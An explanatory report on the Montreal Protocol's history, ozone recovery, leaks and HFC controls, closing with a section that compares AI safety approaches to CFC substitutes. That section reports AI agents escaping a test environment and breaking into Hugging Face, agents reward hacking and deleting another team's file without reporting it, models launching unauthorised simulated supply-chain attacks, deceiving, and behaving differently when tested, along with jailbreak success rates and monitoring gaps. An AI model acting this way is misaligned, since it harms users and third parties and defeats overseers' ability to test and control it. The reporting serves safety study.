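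Cheap ways of saving CFCs could not take consumption to zero, because a new refrigerator or car air conditioner still needed some refrigerant. Americans also owned, by the CFC industry's estimate, more than $135 billion worth of installed products that relied on CFCs, and many of these would still be working after 1996. Owners could keep them running on recovered gas and old stocks, or convert them to a new refrigerant. Recycling therefore reduced demand for new CFCs at first, and later let governments end production before the last CFC machines wore out.

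## Has the hazard been removed?

Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996, but the gases were still in the air, in old refrigerators and in the foam inside buildings. The treaty prevented a far greater loss of ozone, and the ozone layer has begun to recover, though it will probably not return to its 1980 thickness over Antarctica until the 2060s. Factories still leak ozone-depleting chemicals, and several of the substitutes have hazards of their own.

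### A world without the treaty

*What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulates a world in which CFC production kept growing, using a model that calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together. It assumes that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 23 years.

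The simulated world without CFC controls had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe depletion over the poles lasted all year rather than only in spring. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. A stronger upward flow of air had cooled the tropical stratosphere so much that the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole could happen there too. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in summer over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

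In reality, the ozone layer outside the polar regions was only about 2 per cent thinner in 2017–2020 than in 1964–1980, according to NOAA's 2022 assessment. The simulated losses come much sooner than in the EPA's forecasts for the 1987 treaty, which predicted that half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. The EPA made those forecasts before scientists understood how reactions on cloud particles destroy ozone.

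CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. NOAA's assessment estimates that cutting them and the other controlled gases avoids 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century, compared with a world in which they grew by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year. The treaty also protects plants from ultraviolet light, which stunts them and so reduces the carbon dioxide they take out of the air. Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink*, linked models of ozone, climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle, and estimated that without the treaty plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air could have added another 0.5 to 1°C of warming. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how strongly plants would respond to so much ultraviolet light.

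All these estimates depend on decades of uninterrupted growth, a scenario that NOAA's assessment describes as extreme. The growth rate is not absurd, since Swanson and Mason's projection from past behaviour, in which CFC production triples in fifty years, works out at about 2.2 per cent a year. But governments would almost certainly have restricted CFCs at some point as skin cancers multiplied and crops failed, so the simulations are a better guide to the size of the hazard than to the difference that signing a treaty in 1987 made.

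### What is still in the air

In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, told governments that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers production and consumption as the treaty counts them. It leaves out chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the gas in old equipment and foam (known as banks), and everything already in the atmosphere.

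The atmosphere has changed much more slowly than production. By NOAA's measurements, the chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by only 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak to 2020. CFCs supply about three quarters of the chlorine that comes from controlled gases, and their contribution was falling by about 0.7 per cent a year. Natural processes remove between 1 and 2 per cent of the main CFCs each year, so continuing emissions, largely from banks, were offsetting much of the removal.

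WMO gives a more encouraging measure for Antarctica. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere there have come roughly a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. This is compatible with a drop of a tenth in total chlorine, because a tenth of the total is a much larger share of the excess that people added.

NOAA's assessment gives both the present shortfall in ozone and the year in which scientists expect it to disappear:

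| Region | Ozone in 2017–2020, compared with 1964–1980 | Expected return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| World outside the polar regions | 2% lower | About 2040 |
| Northern mid-latitudes | 4% lower | About 2035 |
| Southern mid-latitudes | 5% lower | About 2045 |
| Tropics | 1% lower | Possibly not before 2100 |
| Arctic | Varies too much from year to year for a clear trend | About 2045 |
| Antarctic | Large loss every spring | About 2066 |

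These dates come from the 2022 assessment. NOAA has since published the executive summary of the 2026 assessment and expects to release the full report at the end of the year, so newer dates may replace them.

The early recovery dates outside the poles are partly due to carbon dioxide, which warms the lower atmosphere but cools the upper stratosphere. The reactions that destroy ozone run more slowly in colder air when no clouds are present. Ozone can therefore return to its 1980 level while the stratosphere still contains more chlorine than it did then. In the tropics, climate change also reduces ozone in the lower stratosphere, because faster circulation carries it away.

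Scientists are most confident about the upper stratosphere, where ozone has clearly been increasing since 2000. In the lower stratosphere, which holds more ozone, measurements over the mid-latitudes suggest a small decrease while models predict a small increase. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

The treaty also does not control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming and destroys ozone through reactions of its own. Weighted by ozone depletion potential, human emissions of nitrous oxide in 2020 were more than twice those of all CFCs that year and more than a fifth of CFC emissions at their peak in 1987.

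### Why the ozone hole was small in 2025 and large in 2026

The ozone hole is the area over Antarctica with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone overhead, equivalent to a layer 2.2 millimetres thick. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to NOAA and NASA figures in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). Wang (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that WMO ranked it fourth or fifth smallest, and that its depth and area were well below the 1990–2010 average for a second year running.

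In 2026 the ozone hole was the largest in a decade. NOAA measured an average area of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. On 18 September the hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90 per cent of the record set in September 2000.

Changes in the polar vortex, the ring of winds that seals in the cold Antarctic air, can explain the difference, whereas chlorine levels change too little in a year to do so. Large weather waves rising from the lower atmosphere normally disturb the vortex and bring in warmer air. In 2025 the vortex was weak and the air inside it relatively warm, so fewer of the clouds that activate chlorine could form. In August and September 2026 the waves were unusually weak, and the strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude farther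 from the pole, enclosing a larger area of very cold air.

The lower chlorine level still made the 2026 hole smaller. Paul Newman, who also led the simulation of a world without the treaty, estimates that with chlorine and bromine at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, an increase of roughly a tenth to a fifth. The hole was also shallower than the record holes of ten or twenty years ago, although ozone over the South Pole still fell to 105 Dobson units in mid-October.

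One season can be misleading. The 2019 hole was the smallest since 2002, but the holes of 2020 and 2021 were large and long-lasting. Wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle also affect a hole's size and duration, according to *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes*. Scientists looking for the treaty's effect therefore compare many years and pay most attention to September. Chlorine is still destroying ozone then, and the amount of chlorine affects how fast this happens. By October, chlorine has usually destroyed nearly all the ozone in the coldest layer, so slightly less chlorine makes little difference to what remains. NOAA's assessment finds the strongest and most statistically significant recovery in September.

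### The unreported CFC-11

All parties to the Montreal Protocol were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses by 2010. In 2018 NOAA scientists reported that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected, and concluded that someone was still emitting a lot of it.

They could tell without inspecting any factory because the quantity of a long-lived gas in the atmosphere follows a simple budget:

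emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air / lifetime

The air holds about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 96,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 51,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have made up the other 45,000. The unexpected emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year, which would change the total by only about a quarter of one per cent a year, so detecting them requires very precise measurements. It also requires a good estimate of the lifetime. But an error in the lifetime would shift the result for every year by a similar amount, so scientists can be surer that emissions rose than of their exact level.

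Finding the source required monitoring stations closer to it. A station records a short spike in the gas when the wind blows from an area with a leaking factory. Researchers combined the spikes at stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the winds on those days to work out where the air had come from. Much of it had crossed eastern China. In its assessment, NOAA attributes at least half of the unexpected emissions to a known source region and says a large fraction came from eastern China.

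Emissions of two other gases support that conclusion. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process often produces CFC-12 as well. Eastern China's carbon tetrachloride emissions rose after 2013 to 11,300 tonnes in 2016, then fell to 6,300 tonnes in 2019. Its CFC-12 emissions fell from 3,300 tonnes in 2016 to 500 tonnes in 2019.

Global emissions of CFC-11 dropped to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020, which suggests that most of the unexpected emissions had stopped. The decline in eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the worldwide decrease. Nobody can say whether all the illicit production ended, because estimates of leakage from banks are too uncertain and large parts of the world have no monitoring stations nearby.

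The harm depends on what the gas was used for. If producers used it to blow insulating foam, much of it is still inside the foam and will escape over decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* uses model runs to estimate that recovery would be delayed by a few years if such production had lasted ten years, and by well over a decade if emissions had continued at 67,000 tonnes a year.

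Monitoring worked in this case, but the monitoring network is thin. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed adding stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they could not agree on how host countries would run the stations and took no decision. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Several satellite instruments that track the chemistry of the ozone layer are due to retire within a few years, and no replacements were in place when NOAA's 2022 assessment warned of this.

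### Leaks that the treaty allows

Legal emissions now delay the ozone layer's recovery by longer than illegal CFC-11 emissions do. The treaty exempted feedstock use on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape and that factories would use less of them over time. But feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and about 3.6 per cent of production now typically leaks.

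Together these errors are large. If use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5 per cent had leaked, emissions would have been about a nineteenth of what the newer figures imply (2.63 × 3.6/0.5 ≈ 19). This estimate is rough because different chemicals leak at different rates.

Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that, if leaks continue at the current rate, ozone over the mid-latitudes will recover about seven years later (range six to eleven) than it would with a 0.5 per cent leak. That moves the date from about 2066 to 2073, according to *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* from the University of Bristol, whose researchers worked on the study. By the middle of the century the leaks would also warm the climate as much as about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year,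 comparable to the emissions of France.

The year 2066 causes confusion because it appears in two forecasts. In NOAA's assessment, ozone over Antarctica returns to its 1980 level in 2066. In the mid-latitudes, chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level that year, well after ozone is expected to recover there with the help of carbon dioxide. News reports often treat the two forecasts as one and then announce that the ozone hole will close in 2073.

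The 2006 assessment put the chlorine date at 2049, and it has since slipped by 17 years. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* summarises research into the delay by Megan Lickley of Georgetown University and her colleagues. Part of it arose because scientists revised the lifetimes of the gases and the way they calculate their effect on ozone. The rest came from emissions that earlier assessments had not expected, mainly from feedstock and old equipment, with cheating playing only a minor role.

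Feedstock use has grown partly because manufacturers make several of the refrigerants that replaced CFCs from ozone-depleting chemicals. For example, factories make HFC-125, part of a common blend for home air conditioners, by way of HCFC-123 and HCFC-124, and some of both escapes. Demand for plastics containing fluorine, including those in lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, has also increased feedstock use.

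Some chlorine also comes from chemicals the treaty has never controlled. The most important is the solvent dichloromethane (methylene chloride). It lasts only months in the air, so negotiators did not treat it as a threat to the stratosphere, but emissions grew quickly, mainly in China. If they stay at their 2019 level, they could delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by about five years compared with no emissions, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. Because the gas is so short-lived, stopping the emissions would quickly undo the damage.

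### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HCFCs were always a temporary step because they still contain chlorine. In 2007 the parties agreed to end most HCFC use in developed countries by 2020 and in developing countries by 2030. Chlorine from HCFCs in the lower atmosphere was still rising in 2020, but at less than half the rate NOAA's previous assessment had reported four years earlier. HCFCs supplied about an eighth of the chlorine from controlled gases. HCFC-22, the most common, stays in the atmosphere for about twelve years on average, so most of it will be gone within a few decades of the last emissions.

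HFCs solved the chlorine problem, but they still warm the climate. A gas's global warming potential is the warming caused by a kilogram of it over a period, usually a century, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The treaty uses values of 10,900 for CFC-12 and 1,430 for HFC-134a, so replacing one with the other, kilogram for kilogram, cut the warming effect by almost nine tenths. But the number of air conditioners and refrigerators kept growing, and by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

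In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, the parties met in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, and extended the treaty to HFCs. It was the first time they had controlled chemicals that do not deplete ozone. The limits apply to production and consumption, as they did for CFCs, but each gas counts according to its global warming potential:

| Countries | Limits begin | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
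| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% below baseline by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% below baseline by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others | 2028 | 85% below baseline by 2047 |

This weighting lets companies comply in different ways. The treaty's value for HFC-32 is 675, so a company can supply about twice as much HFC-32 as HFC-134a under the same allowance. The equal blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125 has a value of about 2,090, which gives air conditioner makers a reason to use HFC-32 alone and design for its mild flammability.

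The Kigali Amendment phases down HFCs but sets no end date for the remaining 15 to 20 per cent. When the parties agreed to it, substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs but not all. Some of the remaining uses were also difficult to replace during the CFC phase-out. Asthma inhalers need a third propellant, with new safety tests, and some fire suppression systems, such as those in aircraft, still lack a fully workable alternative.

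Ten years later, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and almost all have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. If countries keep to the schedule, NOAA's assessment projects that HFCs other than HFC-23 will warm the world by about 0.04°C in 2100, compared with 0.3 to 0.5°C without limits. Existing equipment will keep leaking for years after production falls, and the amendment does not require owners to recover the gas.

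Funding is less certain. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the November meeting. The parties agreed on $695 million, roughly half of that. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the rest is unspent funds from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate, and the large unspent balance suggests that countries' ability to carry out projects has been as much of a constraint as money. Even so, the gap is wide, and developing countries have yet to make their largest cuts.

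### HFC-23, the by-product that nobody wants

HFC-23 is one of the strongest greenhouse gases under the treaty, with a global warming potential of 14,800, and hardly any of it comes from people using it. Factories produce it by accident when they make HCFC-22. The process puts fluorine atoms in place of two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform, and sometimes it goes one step too far:

CHCl₃ → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) → CHF₃ (HFC-23)

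A factory can burn the HFC-23 it creates as a by-product of making HCFC-22, and since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required parties to destroy this gas as far as possible. Burning it costs money and usually earns nothing. HCFC-22 production continues because its use as a feedstock, for example for non-stick plastics, is exempt from the phase-out.

Countries' reports suggest they have nearly dealt with HFC-23 emissions, but the air contains far more of the gas than those reports imply. NOAA's assessment gives measured emissions of 17,200 tonnes for 2019, almost eight times the expected 2,200. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) reports that measured emissions had fallen to about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, still five times the level that countries had reported for 2021.

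The *SAP Report on HFC 23*, by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, estimates unexplained HFC-23 emissions in 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, equivalent to about 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the treaty's global warming potential for the gas. The panel considered every other known source and could not account for the difference. China makes 68 per cent of the world's HCFCs, and NRDC cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China account for 20 to 50 per cent of the missing emissions, which leaves at least half without a known location.

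Governments have responded less decisively to HFC-23 than they did to CFC-11. The gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions was among the more contentious subjects at the parties' meeting in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that covers the negotiations. A year later in Kigali, the parties asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, but did not require factory inspections. Unreported CFC-11 was plainly a breach of the treaty, whereas a government can dispute how much HFC-23 can be destroyed, or whether its factories caused the gap at all.

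### Trifluoroacetic acid

HFO-1234yf, the refrigerant in most newer cars, breaks down within days, but what it breaks down into is a further difficulty. After hydroxyl attacks the molecule, a fragment called trifluoroacetyl fluoride remains, and it reacts with water in cloud droplets:

CF₃COF + H₂O → CF₃COOH + HF

The first product is trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA, which comes down in rain. Nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf becomes a molecule of TFA, and the two weigh almost the same, so a kilogram of leaked refrigerant produces about a kilogram of acid. HFC-134a also forms TFA, but in smaller amounts and over many years, which spreads it around the world. HFO-1234yf lasts twelve days, so more of its TFA falls in the region where the cars leak.

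TFA is highly persistent. Rivers carry it to the sea or to lakes without an outlet, plants take it up from the soil, and ordinary water treatment does not remove it. Cutting emissions stops further accumulation but does not lower the existing level in any useful time.

How much this matters depends on the dose. NOAA's 2022 assessment concluded that concentrations of the acid in rain and sea water were generally well below known toxic levels but would rise as HFO use grew. It also concluded that the effects needed further evaluation because the acid lasts so long. At one site in central Europe, the air concentrations of two HFOs rose about tenfold between 2016 and 2020. In July 2026 the University of Bristol announced research linking the newer car refrigerant to rising pollution from "forever chemicals" in Europe, the Environmental News Network reported.

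*The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (Arp et al., 2024) argues that a safe concentration today is little reassurance if concentrations keep rising and nobody can reverse them, and it calls for binding cuts before anyone proves harm. German regulators have proposed classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, citing malformations in the young of rabbits that received high doses. People are exposed to far less, and the evidence does not show that anyone has been harmed, but it does weaken the older assumption that TFA is nearly harmless at any level people might encounter.

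Part of the dispute is about definitions. "Forever chemicals" is the popular name for PFAS, a class of thousands of fluorinated compounds that persist in the environment. One widely used definition includes any molecule with a fully fluorinated carbon atom, which covers TFA, HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf but not HFC-32. Delegates at the November 2025 meeting heard that nearly a third of the gases controlled under the treaty can be classed as PFAS (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Refrigerant producers object to being grouped with long-chain PFAS, which build up in the human body far more than TFA does. Critics answer that persistence alone is a reason for control, as it was for CFCs, which were also close to harmless to breathe.

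Equipment makers can avoid TFA with refrigerants that contain no fluorine, such as isobutane, propane, carbon dioxide and ammonia. Isobutane and propane are flammable, carbon dioxide needs equipment that can withstand very high pressure, and ammonia is toxic.

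## Does advanced AI have anything like a CFC substitute?

Each replacement for CFCs removed one hazard and left or introduced another. HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and isobutane avoids both problems but is flammable. Possible substitutes for advanced AI have to be examined in the same way, hazard by hazard. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across many kinds of work, often acting on their own over long tasks. The best known in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini.

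A substitute would have to be free of the hazard and still do the work people want from advanced AI, such as writing software, doing research and carrying out office tasks for hours without supervision. Someone would also have to show that the hazard was gone, with evidence that convinces people outside the company selling the system.

It was easier to show that a CFC substitute would not harm the ozone layer than it is to show that an AI system is safe. Chemists could see from the formula of HFC-134a that it contained no chlorine, and so could not destroy ozone as CFCs did, before anyone made it in large quantities. Nobody has found an ingredient of AI systems comparable to the chlorine in CFCs. What a system learns in training is stored in billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which researchers can only partly interpret, so developers find out how it behaves mainly by testing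 it. These tests are less reliable than tests on a gas, because an AI system may recognise a test and act differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models pose little risk, acknowledges that they may notice tests more often than the company believes.

### Which hazards would it remove?

Misuse is a person using AI to do harm, such as breaking into computers or designing a biological weapon. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

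Other hazards remain even if nobody misuses the system and it does what its owner wants. Anthropic treats AI that automates AI research as a separate threat, since development could become too fast for people to supervise. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group, warned in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that superhuman systems would also displace workers and concentrate power.

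The table compares five candidates. The terms "drop-in" and "not-in-kind" come from the ozone literature, and applying them to AI is only an analogy.

| Candidate | Ozone counterpart | Hazard it targets | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of system, trained to behave safely | Drop-in substitute | Misalignment and some misuse | Harm that the owner intends, concentration of power |
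| The same kind of system without dangerous knowledge | Drop-in substitute with a smaller dose of the hazard, as with HCFCs | Misuse | Misalignment |
| Narrow or tool-like systems | Not-in-kind substitute | Misalignment over long tasks | Misuse of the tools |
| "Scientist AI", which answers questions but does not act | Not-in-kind substitute | Misalignment | Misuse of the answers |
| Systems with a formal safety guarantee | Either, depending on the system | Whatever the guarantee covers | Whatever it omits |

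### The same system, trained to behave safely

Developers already try to make their systems safer without changing what customers buy. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers give it practice tasks and reward the behaviour they want, such as refusing dangerous requests and staying within the permissions users grant. They can also add controls outside the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test the model must pass before staff may use it.

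How attractive this is depends on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe one that does the same job. A company would have little reason to sell the unsafe version if there were no tax, but if the tax were large, the safe system would be like HFC-134a in 1980, which no customer would pay for.

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training small models to be helpful and harmless lowered their scores on standard language tests, while models with 13 billion or more parameters did as well or better after the same training. Those tests used short questions, but the present concern is agents that work for hours. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the new model as both the most intelligent and the most aligned in the world, which suggests that safety training reduced its capability only slightly.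 A proper measurement would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the safety training.

Examples of delay are easier to find. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

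A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra outright, having planned to release it in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned. The episode resembles DuPont's decision in 1987 to drop HCFC-133a after it caused tumours in rats, because in both cases a safety test was strict enough to stop a product and the company had another candidate.

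Even a few weeks' pause can matter a great deal to a company whose rivals continue. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially", including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei had a reason to stress the cost because he was defending the company's record, but two rival companies have now accepted visible costs for safety.

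### How often do agents cheat?

The best comparison of how well this training works comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

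| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All eight are the same broad kind of system, but their cheating rates differ almost eighty-fold. Cheating is therefore not a fixed property of the technology the way releasing chlorine is of CFC-12. The companies with the lowest rates also sell some of the most capable models, so the table shows no sign that honesty reduces capability much. The companies differ in many other ways, though, including how much they spend on training.

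A low average cheating rate can hide a scenario in which an agent cheats often. If an agent cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, its average would be 0.8 per cent (20/25). At that rate, a million tasks a day would include 8,000 cases of cheating, if real work resembled the tests. Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

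Gray Swan scores defences against misuse separately, by how often an attacker can trick a model into helping with a weapon. For biological weapons, one attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time, and against Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance against Astra after about 24 tries:

1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁴ ≈ 0.51

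A forbidden answer is still far from a working weapon, and companies can suspend an account long before someone builds one. But such controls also fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

### Has anyone shown that these systems are safe?

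A newer model can be worse than an older one on a particular behaviour. OpenAI marketed GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model in the world. Before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked it to complete a security exercise in a fully simulated world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it made unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people go on to install. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt.

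According to The Decoder, AISI had already found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on security evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action in its reasoning and then took the action anyway. AISI counted such cases by having another AI model read each record, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because that model misses some. AISI also warned that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating did not, since a more capable model can find methods that are harder to detect.

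Anthropic has made the most detailed public case that its models are safe enough. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that its monitoring would probably catch lesser misalignment before it caused a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

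Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

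The review was brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's reason for reassurance is discouraging for anyone hoping for a substitute, because it weakens as the models improve, whereas a safe refrigerant must stay safe in a bigger refrigerator.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger drew a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Hubinger thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones, partly because people will find it harder to judge the work of systems that know more than they do. Optimists can answer that developers improve their methods with each generation, as the gap between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests, but that answer holds only if tests keep finding the models' faults.

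Trade secrets make outside checking harder. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. CFC producers solved the same problem by having an accounting firm merge their lists of impurities. An AI company's methods are harder to disguise because the evidence often concerns one particular model.

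This candidate has reached the last stage of readiness because companies sell it at scale, but nobody has shown it to be safe. Companies likewise sold CFCs for more than forty years before anyone asked what they did in the stratosphere.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can download them and run them privately. Training such a model to refuse dangerous requests gives weak protection, because a user can retrain it to comply. Moonshot instead removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026.

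Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Further training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The safer model was still more than twice as good at hacking as the one it replaced. The comparison with HCFCs is too generous to the safer model, because HCFC-22 does only a small fraction of a CFC's damage to ozone, while the released Kimi kept about nine tenths of the unfiltered version's score.

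The released model seems to have kept its useful abilities. In its announcement on the Kimi site, Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. But finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same understanding as finding and fixing one, so a company that wants its model to be excellent at programming cannot remove all of its hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought it unusual for a launch announcement to explain so frankly how the company had measured and reduced a dangerous skill.

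Knowledge that overlaps less with ordinary work may be easier to remove. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that excluded material relevant to biological weapons. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and kept their other abilities. The knowledge was also hard to add afterwards, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny compared with 2026 models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

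The main objection is that nobody can recall an open model, so a filter that leaves too much behind cannot be corrected in the copies already in use. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had found that even Kimi K3, which scored 33 per cent on Moonshot's test, could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own when directed by a person and given a first foothold in a network. A defender of the filtering can reply that DeepSeek's model was already freely available and scored higher, so the release added little to what attackers could do. The reply is fair for one release, but every developer who stays just behind the most dangerous open model could use it.

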